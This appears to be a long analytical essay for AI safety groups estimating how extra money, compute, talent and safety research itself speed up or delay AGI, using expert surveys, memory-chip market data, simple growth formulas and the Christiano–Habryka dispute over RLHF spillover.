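### What researchers think drove progress

The spending record can't show how much progress there would have been if a single input had been smaller, but surveys can collect experts' estimates. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts put this question to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It contacted about 4,271 of them and received 738 responses, some partial. Each respondent saw only a random selection of the survey's questions.

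| Imagined change in the past | Median loss of AI progress |
|---|---|
| Cost of computing fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Half the work on training datasets | 50% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half the funding | 35% |
| Half the researcher effort | 25% |

The results for cheap computing and funding can't be compared directly, because the computing question involved a larger change. If the cost of computing falls fivefold instead of twentyfold, a dollar buys only a quarter as much computing by the end, which is equivalent to two halvings. In the funding question, budgets were halved once and stayed at that level. Per halving, the 60% loss for computing is not very different from the 35% loss for funding.

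The rows also overlap, because funding pays for researchers, datasets and computing, and more of all three leads to better algorithms. This overlap is one reason the losses add up to far more than 100% and can't be read as shares of the credit.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked the same questions in a larger survey in October 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They received 2,778 responses from authors at six publication venues, a response rate of 15%. Respondents again rated the falling cost of computing as the most important input, and thought all five inputs had contributed substantially. Individual answers varied widely, and unexpectedly many were 0% or 100%, so the researchers suspected that some people had misunderstood the question. People working in industry were less likely to respond, although they tend to know most about large training runs.

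The funding answer implies a much longer delay than the rule from the previous section. Losing 35% of a decade's progress leaves the field where it would have been after six and a half years, a delay of three and a half years. Under the rule, halving all research inputs delays progress by the time those inputs take to double, which is between five and nine months at the growth rates used above. The rule would give three and a half years only if inputs grew by about 22% a year, and the compute in the largest training runs has grown far faster than that.

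Part of the discrepancy may come from how people measure progress. In the 2023 survey, 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there. If the field moved twice as fast in the second half of the decade, losing 35% of the progress means a delay of about 2.6 years, still several times what the rule gives. Respondents may also believe that small budgets rule out some discoveries, which the equations do not allow for.

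An earlier survey suggests that compute has a smaller effect. In 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and two colleagues asked experts how unlimited compute would affect AI progress. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that most expected progress to increase by 50% or more. With a 50% increase, nine years of progress would take six, which would matter a lot to a safety group but is a small return on unlimited compute. The survey had no comparable question about data or talent, so it can't be used to rank the three.

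### Talent for a project, compute for the field

Gelles and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran a survey in mid-2022. They listed 27,172 authors with US affiliations and 3,894 people in industry, and received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, together less than 2% of the list. About two thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities and 29% worked in industry.

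CSET's respondents said that people mattered most to their own work. For the project that had contributed most to their field, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers or engineers, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

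In the two years before the survey, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute. But 43% had never rejected a project for that reason, and respondents more often rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute.

CSET's respondents ranked talent first for their own projects but compute first for the field. When asked what had driven AI progress as a whole over the past decade, 59% strongly agreed that more compute had, while only 32% said the same of more researchers. Their answers about their own projects seem to contradict the AI Impacts results, where researcher effort came last, but talent can matter most to a project without mattering most to the field. A project may fail without one particular specialist, while a field that loses half its researchers still has the other half, who would have duplicated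 some of the lost work.

Respondents expected compute to matter less in future. Only 40% strongly agreed that it would drive the next decade's progress, while the share who strongly agreed about better algorithms rose from 31% for past progress to 53% for the next decade. They answered months before ChatGPT appeared, and probably few of them had run experiments on the scale that the leading companies now do. CSET reports that the heaviest users of compute worried more about not having enough of it and more often made it their top budget priority. Frontier companies are more like those users than like a typical university lab.

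### Interviews about nearly unlimited labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with only five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers found them through their own professional networks and asked each one to imagine the AI workforce that Davidson and Houlden assume, equal to 900 times the company's existing research labour, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate.

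The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and stressed how unsure they were. Most thought the time experiments take to run would limit progress. One said experiments were already waiting for compute, so more labour would not speed things up enormously.

They disagreed about how much more clever researchers could get out of the same chips. Some thought choosing experiments better would bring small gains, because people already choose well and the results are noisy. Others expected large gains. For example, an AI workforce could read all the published research, and might run a higher share of the few experiments that turn out to be very valuable. One researcher wanted to count it as a bug when a team runs an experiment and only afterwards realises that it asked the wrong question. Avoiding all such mistakes would save a lot of compute.

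Small experiments are another way around the compute shortage. They take little compute, and writing the code is often the slow part, so extra labour would help a great deal. But some methods only work at large scale. One example the researchers gave was training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a company that tested it only on small models might have dropped it.

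### Whether compute caps the gain from labour

The disagreement is about how easily labour can replace compute in research. Economists often describe this with a formula like the following:

research speed = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour and E is compute for experiments, both set to 1 today. The equal weights of one half are an assumption. The exponent ρ determines how well one input can substitute for the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the square root of L × E, and more labour always helps. If ρ is negative, adding labour without adding compute cannot raise the result above a fixed limit.

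The table shows research speed relative to today when labour grows and compute stays fixed. The values of ρ are illustrative.

| ρ | Twice the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 30 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |

The four cases are almost impossible to tell apart with twice the labour, but with 900 times the labour, the fastest is fifteen times as fast as the slowest. Ordinary hiring data therefore can't show which case is right. The interviewees' range of 2 to 20 covers most of the table. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate for the same imagined workforce is an eightfold speed-up, which falls between the second and third rows.

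METR's evidence from Anthropic counts somewhat against the bottom row. If AI accounts for all of the 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, the bottom row would require at least 19 times as much research labour, but Anthropic's engineers reported only a fourfold productivity gain. However, the low end of METR's interval is a 1.5-fold acceleration, for which three times the labour might be enough, and different weights in the formula would raise the ceiling.

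The dispute also matters to safety groups because it affects how much extra money will speed up research once AI does most of the work. If ρ is −1 and labour is 900 times today's level, 10% more experimental compute makes research almost 10% faster, because compute is the only scarce input. If ρ is 0, research speeds up by about 5%. People who doubt that AI labour alone can cause an explosion in progress therefore have more reason to watch spending on chips.

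One interviewee expected a company with abundant AI labour to use some of it to get more compute, for example by having its AI systems work for paying customers. The ceiling would then rise over time, and how fast it rose would depend on how quickly suppliers could deliver chips and power.

### Which inputs rank highest

Compute appears to be the most important input to AI progress. It ranked first in both AI Impacts surveys and in CSET's question about the past decade, and most of Forethought's interviewees named it as the main constraint. Epoch AI also considers it the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. Algorithms and data come next, though better algorithms are partly a product of compute. Adding more researchers of typical ability ranks lowest. Exceptional researchers may rank much higher, judging by answers to CSET's questions about individual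 projects and the salaries that leading companies pay.

The ranking is much more reliable than any estimate of the size of the effect. Taken at face value, the 2022 survey answer on funding implies that 10% more funding would bring AGI forward by about four to six months, compared with 22 to 38 days under the rule. The rule deserves more weight because its assumptions are explicit, while the survey respondents may not have meant the same thing by "progress". A cautious group could still use six months as a high estimate. In the illustrative figures, a six-month speedup would raise the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 from 30% to about 32%.

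## Why extra money may do little or even cause delay

In every calculation so far, extra money brings AGI forward by at least a little, but that could be wrong. The money may raise the price of chips without producing many more of them, or buy gains too small to matter. It may also draw researchers away from a better approach, or lead to a crash that delays AGI by more than the boom sped it up.

### Higher prices instead of more chips

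Memory chips are the clearest example of this problem. AI processors need DRAM, a fast working memory, to hold the model they are running, and data centres need NAND, a slower kind, for storage. If either is in short supply, spending on other chips achieves less.

In the third quarter of 2026, buyers spent nearly five times as much on NAND as a year earlier but received only 14% more of it, according to Multiplayer.it's *Memorie NAND, ricavi quintuplicati in un anno*, citing estimates from Counterpoint Research. Spending on DRAM rose 24.5% from the previous quarter, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, while ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026) puts the growth in shipments at about 4%. In the second quarter, DRAM revenue rose 59.5% while shipments grew only modestly, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in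 Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

These figures give a rough idea of how much extra spending turns into extra chips:

share that buys volume = ln(growth in quantity) / ln(growth in spending)

The share is about 0.08 for NAND and 0.18 for DRAM. If memory limited research compute and extra money bought memory at the same rate, 10% more spending would yield only 0.8% to 1.7% more compute. The shift of 22 to 38 days estimated with the earlier rule would shrink to two to seven days. The true share could be lower, because shipments would have grown somewhat even without the extra money.

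It could also be higher for AI companies, because they can outbid buyers outside AI. For example, Motorola's newest Edge phone has half the storage of the previous one, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. But those buyers have a limited amount of memory to give up. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports that analysts expect AI data centres to use roughly 70% of the world's DRAM this year. Taking the remaining 30% would give them about 43% more, and they could do it only once. After that, frontier companies would have to outbid other AI companies or move their own chips from serving customers to research.

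Experienced researchers are scarce too. A company that hires one from a rival raises salaries without adding anyone to the field. The evidence on electricity is thinner. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which compute can keep growing at its current rate until about 2030 without being limited by energy production or chip manufacturing, but it describes the evidence on whether energy supply can keep pace as limited. Even if national supply is ample, a data centre cannot draw on it until it has a grid connection.

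High prices do pay for new factories. Memory makers now ask customers to prepay 25% to 30% of their orders or share the cost of building plants, according to Hindustan Times. In June, the Korean companies SK, Samsung and Naver announced $880 billion of chip plants and data centres, according to Gray in *Korea's Stock Market Crashed $1 Trillion*. But major new DRAM factories won't start opening until 2028, and UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026* reports that most new NAND capacity will come in 2029 or later. Money spent on memory today will therefore increase supply mostly near the end of the decade, much as in the column of the illustrative table where only late dates move.

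Counterpoint expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028, or about 22% a year. If memory supply limited the growth of research compute to that rate, a company that managed to get 10% more compute would gain almost six months under the same rule. So a shortage makes extra compute harder to buy but more valuable.

Micron's chief executive expects the supply of memory chips to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and SK Hynix's finance chief expects shortages through 2030. Both companies profit when customers fear a shortage, so delivery times are better evidence. The market research firm TrendForce put the wait for DRAM at 19 weeks in early November, compared with about eight in a balanced market, according to ASCII's *メモリ不足まだ続く DRAM納期短縮も、供給は「非常に逼迫」* (2026). If the wait falls towards eight weeks while AI budgets keep growing, supply is catching up. If it stays near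 19 weeks after the new factories open, extra money is probably still going mostly into higher prices.

### When each gain costs more than the last

Even if companies can get the chips, each further improvement may cost several times as much as the one before. In an older CSET analysis of AI programming, raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. A $1 billion model would reach about 80%, and a $1 trillion model only 90%. Beyond $100 million, each tenfold increase removes about a fifth of the remaining failures. But by the time CSET published these figures, users had already beaten them by finding better ways to apply existing models.

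Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for a frontier training run costs about $500 million, and that the next generation will cost $1–10 billion. If customers don't pay enough to justify this spending, companies may sharply cut their investment, and progress would then depend more on better algorithms. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as past trends predicted.

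The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", as he wrote in an online exchange, Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. Companies can use more compute in three ways, and he thinks each is approaching its limits:

- Initial training on text is running out of good text.
- Reinforcement learning could use perhaps ten times more compute before it matched initial training, and then perhaps ten times more again.
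- Letting a model work longer on each problem makes every answer more expensive.

Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of the gains from reinforcement learning come from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. Overall, he expects adding compute to matter about half as much as it has since 2020, unless somebody finds a new way to use it.

METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, which partly supports him. But the acceleration suggests that AI's own contribution to research can more than offset a weaker return on chips. It also counts against the most pessimistic of the OECD's four scenarios for 2030, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce. In that scenario, rapid gains end soon after 2025.

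*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that spending is only one source of effective compute. Better algorithms multiply it by about three each year and better hardware by about 1.4, so together they increase it tenfold every 1.6 years. This growth would continue even if AI spending stopped growing as a share of the economy. But the threefold figure may be too high in that case, because researchers found those algorithms while their compute for experiments was growing quickly.

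Diminishing returns delay AGI, but they do not necessarily reduce the time that extra money saves. Under the earlier rule, a permanent 10% increase saves the same number of days however little each doubling achieves. The saving does shrink if something else replaces part of compute's contribution. For example, if AI researchers replace half of it, the saving falls from 22–38 days to 11–19 days. If no amount of compute can produce AGI with current methods, buying more saves no time.

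Next year will test Ord's forecast, but the usual benchmarks may not show a slowdown. As he notes, time horizons could keep rising partly because companies spend more on each answer. Tracking what models can do at a fixed cost per task would be more informative. If that keeps improving at its recent rate through 2027, returns are not falling. Ord is probably right if most of the improvement comes from more expensive answers instead.

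### If AGI needs another approach

Most of the new money goes into large language models. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that this had delayed AGI. He estimated that OpenAI had set progress back by "probably like 5-10 years". Leading companies had stopped publishing their best research, he said, and language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room", drawing resources away from other ideas. He recalled that progress had been faster around 2015, with perhaps a thousandth as many people in the field, because they explored more directions.

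Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and another critic of language models, has said that his research plan could succeed in five to ten years if everything went well. If he is right, each year that such plans are short of money or staff could delay AGI.

Both men favour alternatives to language models, and a count of researchers or funding by approach would be stronger evidence than their impressions. Chollet's own figure is also evidence against those impressions. If the field has a thousand times as many people as in 2015 and 99% of them work on language models, the remaining 1% is still ten times the size of the whole field in 2015.

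Language models have also done better than Chollet expected on his own test, ARC, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. He described existing AI as having reached a plateau on it, and on the day of the interview he and a co-founder launched a contest with a target score of 85%. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation confirmed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version of the puzzles. This doesn't settle the argument, because today's models do much more than train on more text. They also practise by trial and error and reason at length before answering. But the companies that Chollet blamed for narrowing the field developed many of those methods.

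Some of the boom's money reaches people pursuing other approaches. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion. Researchers with other ideas can also use the same chips and software, and have language models write code for their experiments. Chollet himself thought the best approach to ARC would combine building blocks learned by a model with a deeper search for ways to put them together.

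This help is worth less during a shortage, because small laboratories pay the same inflated price for memory as companies with billions to spend. It also doesn't reduce secrecy, although rivals have limited secrecy's damage by copying.

Suppose the boom saves g years if language models lead to AGI, and costs d years if AGI needs another approach. If p is the probability that it does, the boom delays AGI on average when

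p × d > (1 − p) × g

If the boom saves one year in worlds where the current approach works, and causes Chollet's delay of five to ten years in worlds that need another, the average AGI date moves later once p exceeds 17% (for a five-year delay) or 9% (for ten). That average should not reassure a safety group much, because the chance of early arrival could still go up. The boom would bring AGI forward where the current approach works, while the delay would hardly lower the chance of AGI before 2031, since the worlds that need another approach mostly have late dates already.

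Chollet's case would become much stronger if language models stalled despite growing budgets and a small, poorly funded group then succeeded with a different method. But if AI systems built on language models helped researchers find and test that method, the boom might have delayed AGI only slightly or even sped it up.

### A boom followed by a bust

The boom could also end before it produces AGI. The largest data-centre operators now spend almost all the cash their businesses generate, so further growth depends on revenue rising or investors staying patient. OpenAI says it benefits from the loop described earlier, in which compute leads to revenue that pays for more compute. Its graphs show compute and revenue each roughly tripling every year.

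In a thread with Tremlett, Ord doubts that compute caused OpenAI's revenue growth. He thinks it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford, and he does not believe that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue. If he is right, a large injection of outside money could leave spending far ahead of income.

This example illustrates how much a crash might slow progress. Suppose research compute would normally grow 2.5-fold a year, but a boom raises growth to fourfold a year for two years. A crash then stops all growth for two years, after which normal growth resumes. Algorithmic progress follows the same simplified equation as in the earlier comparison of bursts and lasting increases.

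| AGI without the boom | AGI with boom and bust | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years away | 1.4 years away | 7 months earlier |
| 3 years away | 2.3 years away | 8 months earlier |
| 4 years away | 4.6 years away | 8 months later |
| 10 years away | 11.0 years away | 12 months later |

If AGI was two or three years away, it still comes sooner, because most of the necessary progress happens before the crash or soon after it. But if AGI was further away, it comes later. The illustrative figures give a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. If that chance is spread evenly over four years, the chance by the end of 2028 rises from 15% to 21%, while the chance by the end of 2030 falls to about 26.5%. A group that looked only at the 2030 figure would conclude that it had more time when it needed to hurry.

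If AGI is still far off, the boom's effect on its arrival depends on how likely a crash is and how long the resulting freeze lasts. A one-year freeze would roughly cancel the time gained from the boom. A two-year freeze would produce a net delay about as long as the time the boom would have saved without a crash, so the boom delays late AGI on average only if such a freeze is more likely than not. If a crash might have come anyway, only the increase in its likelihood or severity counts as an effect of the extra money.

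Two flat years may be too pessimistic, because the chips from the boom would still exist. SemiAnalysis' *Memory Mania* explains that memory makers commit billions to factories before prices turn, so supply can keep growing well into a downturn. Howell's *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity after the present shortage. Companies that survived a crash could then buy memory cheaply. But a company short of cash might move chips from research to paying customers, which would reduce its research compute even if it kept every chip.

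A fall in share prices is not enough to cause such a freeze. Between 22 June and 16 July 2026, Korea's main stock index lost more than a quarter of its value and SK Hynix fell 38%, according to Gray. But memory revenue rose again in the third quarter, and the largest data-centre operators kept increasing their spending. Long contracts may have helped, since SK Hynix has sold its DRAM through 2029. Signs of a bust would include operators cancelling data centres, cutting their spending plans for the following year or giving up memory they had partly paid for. If AI revenue grows faster than spending for several quarters, a crash becomes less likely, and more of the boom's gain should last.

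## How much a safety group's own work speeds up AI

So far the extra money has come from outside the safety field, but safety groups can also make AGI arrive sooner. A technique that makes an AI system safer often makes it more useful too, and revenue from useful products funds more research. Capability spillover is the part of a safety result that also makes AI systems more capable or easier to sell.

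Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give truthfulness as an example of safety work that can also speed up AI. A model that makes fewer false statements misleads fewer people, but it is also a better product. Learning what users prefer is similar, since search engines, advertisers and translation services already do it to improve their systems.

### How safety work reaches the frontier

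Safety groups can speed up AI without inventing a new technique, because their tests and demonstrations can attract investors. For example, Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, gave Princeton University $1,045,620 to develop a benchmark for AI agents that do software engineering. Safety groups can use the results to warn governments how much programming AI can already do, but AI companies can also work to raise their scores and show them to investors.

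Paul Christiano, who once led a safety team at OpenAI, defends this kind of measurement in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). His "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing such information are five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI. He argues that outsiders learn the most from it because the people pushing progress fastest already know their models well. Christiano has a stake in the question, since he helped start the evaluation group that later became METR.

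Money and staff can also move from safety organisations to frontier companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explains his move to a job helping design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. A hire like this may make Claude safer and more dependable, which may win Anthropic more customers.

Some people have started AI companies for safety reasons. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to build safe AI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues later left it to found Anthropic. He told Fortune (2023) that they believed more compute would keep making models better, but that models also needed alignment or safety. Anthropic is now one of the leading AI companies. Its founding sped up AI only to the extent that its investors and staff would otherwise have contributed less to AI progress, or that rivals worked faster to keep up.

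Safety results can speed up AI by reassuring people. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering what happens inside a model, acknowledges that its own work carries this risk. If people worry less about models that only pretend to share their developers' goals, companies and countries may race harder.

### The dispute over RLHF

The best-known argument about spillover is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. The main alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate good examples.

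Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until around the end of 2020, and he still defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). When he started, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they had little interest in how the method might fail with more powerful systems. A working version would let people study those failures. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also build on RLHF.

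He thought RLHF research did little harm, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He added that safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up. He compared holding back RLHF to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes would hurt more and the public would oppose new ones.

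He concedes that the timing may have been wrong. Most of the follow-up research went poorly with GPT-3 and only started working with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting at about a hundredth of the model size they turned out to need. Safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked with small models.

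Within months of ChatGPT's release, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had the same impact as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited RLHF with at least half of that impact. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work, since the only other company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had worked on the original at OpenAI.

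Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, released when few people had noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He thought supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He also thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway.

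Two commenters' comparisons of OpenAI models give some evidence of how much RLHF mattered. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated answers and used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003, though it may also have changed other things. One commenter, who worked with the models most days, found the improvement from 002 to 003 less clear than the improvement from the base model to 002. Another, who had run small Turing tests on 002, found ChatGPT much better at dialogue.

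The second comparison is with Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released in Bing in February 2023, which soon became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka cited a guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". One commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Another suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent bad ones. That would help explain why companies cared a great deal about RLHF even though it barely changed test scores.

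### From dollars to weeks

Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that figure, so they disagreed less about the $10 billion than they had first thought, but they still disagreed about how far it moved the date of AGI. The table compares their estimates with the rule derived earlier, in which a permanent rise of x in research compute brings AGI forward by ln(1 + x) / ln(G) years.

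| Estimate | How much sooner AGI arrives |
|---|---|
| Christiano, for 2–5% more total investment | 1–2 weeks |
| The rule, if research compute grows 5 times a year | 4–11 days |
| The rule, if it grows 2.5 times a year | 8–19 days |
| Christiano, for the whole ChatGPT release | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka, for ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano's first estimate fits the rule well. He guessed that a rise lasting only one year would bring AGI less than a week closer, and the rule's version for a short burst gives an even smaller speedup.

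Habryka's figure is higher partly because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted would speed up AGI three to five times as much per dollar as average AI investment, much of which goes into applications. Multiplying the 2–5% by three to five gives 6–25% more frontier research. Under the rule, that saves 13 to 51 days if research compute grows fivefold a year, or 23 to 89 days if it grows 2.5-fold. The 89-day figure is well within Habryka's range of 56 to 112 days.

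A smaller estimate of total investment has much the same effect. One commenter thought that the major companies would invest only about $50 billion between them in 2023. If so, an extra $10 billion is a 20% increase and brings AGI forward by 41 to 73 days. But this correction and Habryka's multiplier both remove spending that has little to do with AGI, so applying both would remove some of it twice.

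Replaceability, the degree to which others would have done the same work anyway, greatly reduces the estimated speedup. Christiano wanted to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He thought people would have noticed what the models could do by the release of GPT-4, which came less than four months after ChatGPT. Suppose ChatGPT raised investment by 5% for four months, after which investment would have risen anyway. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and AGI was three years away at the start, this burst of extra investment brings AGI forward by less than half a day. That estimate may be too low, since GPT-4 also used RLHF and arrived in a market that ChatGPT had already created.

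The effect on the race between AI developers is the hardest part to measure. Habryka worried about Google and Microsoft joining the race because he considered them less careful than the existing leaders and expected that their commitment would make AI harder to regulate. Another commenter pointed out that large companies often support rules that burden smaller competitors, and that a sudden shock can make the public more willing to regulate AI. Christiano thought it might even be good if the public woke up to AI earlier.

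Christiano also objected to large estimates in general, because the claimed effects of OpenAI, Google's decisions, GPT-3 and everything else seemed to add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. This objection doesn't rule out Habryka's figure because, as Christiano later pointed out, the total variation depends on the sum of the causes' variances, not the sum of their effects. If investment varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each account for $10 billion. Several people can also each be necessary to the same result, like two founders who would not have started a company alone.

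Christiano seems closer to the truth about the date. Habryka's estimate holds only if most of the money was aimed at frontier research and others would have been slow to build something similar. But Habryka has the better case that RLHF mattered commercially. He recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano had once argued that companies would already be working on RLHF if the lack of it were holding back sales. In that case, companies' lack of interest was poor evidence that the spillover would be small.

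Christiano guessed, in a footnote added much later, that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He also placed himself among the hundred people who accelerated AI most during those years, but not in the top ten.

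### Two decisions at OpenAI

Christiano thought that safety-minded people had sped up AI more by helping to train large language models than by developing RLHF. *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the company's founders, gives first-hand reasons for that training work. One founder says RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because earlier models weren't smart enough for it. Another adds that OpenAI's safety team did the scaling work partly because it thought forecasting AI trends was important for getting people to take safety seriously.

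These are recollections from years later, and other people at OpenAI had their own reasons to build larger models. The underlying methods also came from outside safety work. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind these models, and Alec Radford introduced generative pre-training at OpenAI, according to Christiano. Others would probably have combined the two and scaled them up eventually.

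But "eventually" could mean a substantial delay, and nobody knows how long others would have taken. Amodei told Fortune that his group was among the first to believe in scaling and believed in it more strongly than most people at OpenAI. If the group brought large language models forward by three months, and all later progress also came three months earlier, it sped up AGI by about as much as Habryka estimates ChatGPT did.

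Funders can speed up AI too. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, although most of OpenAI's work at the time was advancing AI. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with another board member. Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's benefit to come from this partnership.

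One of its reasons for funding OpenAI, a company trying to build AGI, was the possibility of short timelines. It thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would fairly likely have far more influence than organisations working only on reducing risk. The published explanation doesn't estimate how much the grant might speed up OpenAI, and none of the planned follow-up questions were about speed.

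OpenAI had other major sources of funding, so it could probably have replaced Open Philanthropy's $30 million by raising money sooner. Its reputation among safety researchers may have been harder to replace. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI mainly gained recognition as a safety venture from the grant, which by his count was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If that recognition helped OpenAI hire people who would otherwise have avoided frontier research, the grant sped up AI more than the money alone would suggest.

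### Could faster progress now prevent a jump later?

If computing power accumulates while AI research moves slowly, a company that finds the right method could suddenly run it on an enormous amount of hardware. Researchers call this stock of unused computing power an overhang. Earlier progress uses up the overhang gradually and gives people time to react.

Unspent money can also create an overhang. In his post on RLHF, Christiano preferred a world in which training transformative AI costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion. A field can scale up very quickly from low spending, but it has less room to do so once it spends heavily.

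*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* puts numbers on a related case, improvements to AI agents. Christiano guesses that speeding up AI by one day through better agents gives back about half a day later, because companies have already made the easy improvements. He considers anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. He also guesses that a later day is worth about twice as much for safety, since researchers will be able to study systems closer to the dangerous ones. The loss from each day of speed-up, measured in today's days, is then

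loss = 1 − c × v

where c is the time given back and v is the value of a later day compared with one now. With his central guesses, c = 0.5 and v = 2, the loss is zero. If no time comes back, the whole day is lost. If 0.9 days come back, the speed-up is worth 0.8 of a day to safety.

Christiano applies this mainly to neglected kinds of research. In 2023, he worried that companies might spend billions on larger models and only millions on agents. Companies now invest heavily in agents, so extra work on them probably gives back less time. He puts c well below zero for more or better chips, meaning a speed-up now leads to further speed-up later. Buying up existing chips is different, because the next increase has to wait for new ones.

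The argument also assumes that the stock of chips keeps growing when AI research slows down. But memory makers are building factories largely because of demand from AI companies, so weaker demand would mean fewer chips. Early success can also attract money that speeds up later research. Christiano has heard this objection and thinks the evidence points the other way, but he admits it isn't straightforward.

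Short timelines weaken the argument further. If AGI arrives in 2028, there may be no time to recover the lost days. A safety group should therefore set c to zero unless it can name the later improvements that its work would use up and explain why they would otherwise have come within a short period.

### Estimating the effect of one project

A safety group can estimate the net effect of a project in four steps:

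1. Estimate the spillover, x, as the percentage increase in frontier research compute that would help AI companies equally.
2. Multiply by the chance that nobody else would have produced the result at about the same time.
3. Convert the answer into days with the rule.
4. Compare the lost time with the safety gain, discounted for replaceability in the same way.

*Representation Engineering* includes a useful checklist for the first step, which covers whether the work improves general abilities such as reasoning, planning or efficiency, and whether it improves safety only by improving capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns about safety scores that rise along with general capability. Ordinary progress would probably have produced much of the gain in such a score without the project.

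This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Suppose five researchers spend two years on a method that helps people find mistakes in AI-written code. The method also makes AI a better programmer, which helps frontier companies as much as a 0.5% increase in research compute would. Under the rule, that brings AGI forward by 1.1 days if compute grows fivefold a year, or 2.0 days if it grows 2.5-fold. If there is an 80% chance that a company would have developed the method at about the same time anyway, the expected shift is a fifth as large, about five to ten hours.

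If 2,000 people work on AI safety, the field loses 1.2 to 2.2 researcher-years of work by losing that time. Suppose the method would be worth 100 researcher-years of typical safety work if nobody else developed it. The same 80% chance that someone else will develop it reduces this to 20. Subtracting the project's ten researcher-years of staff time and the lost time leaves a net gain of about eight researcher-years. Counting each lost day double, because it comes near the end, doesn't change the decision.

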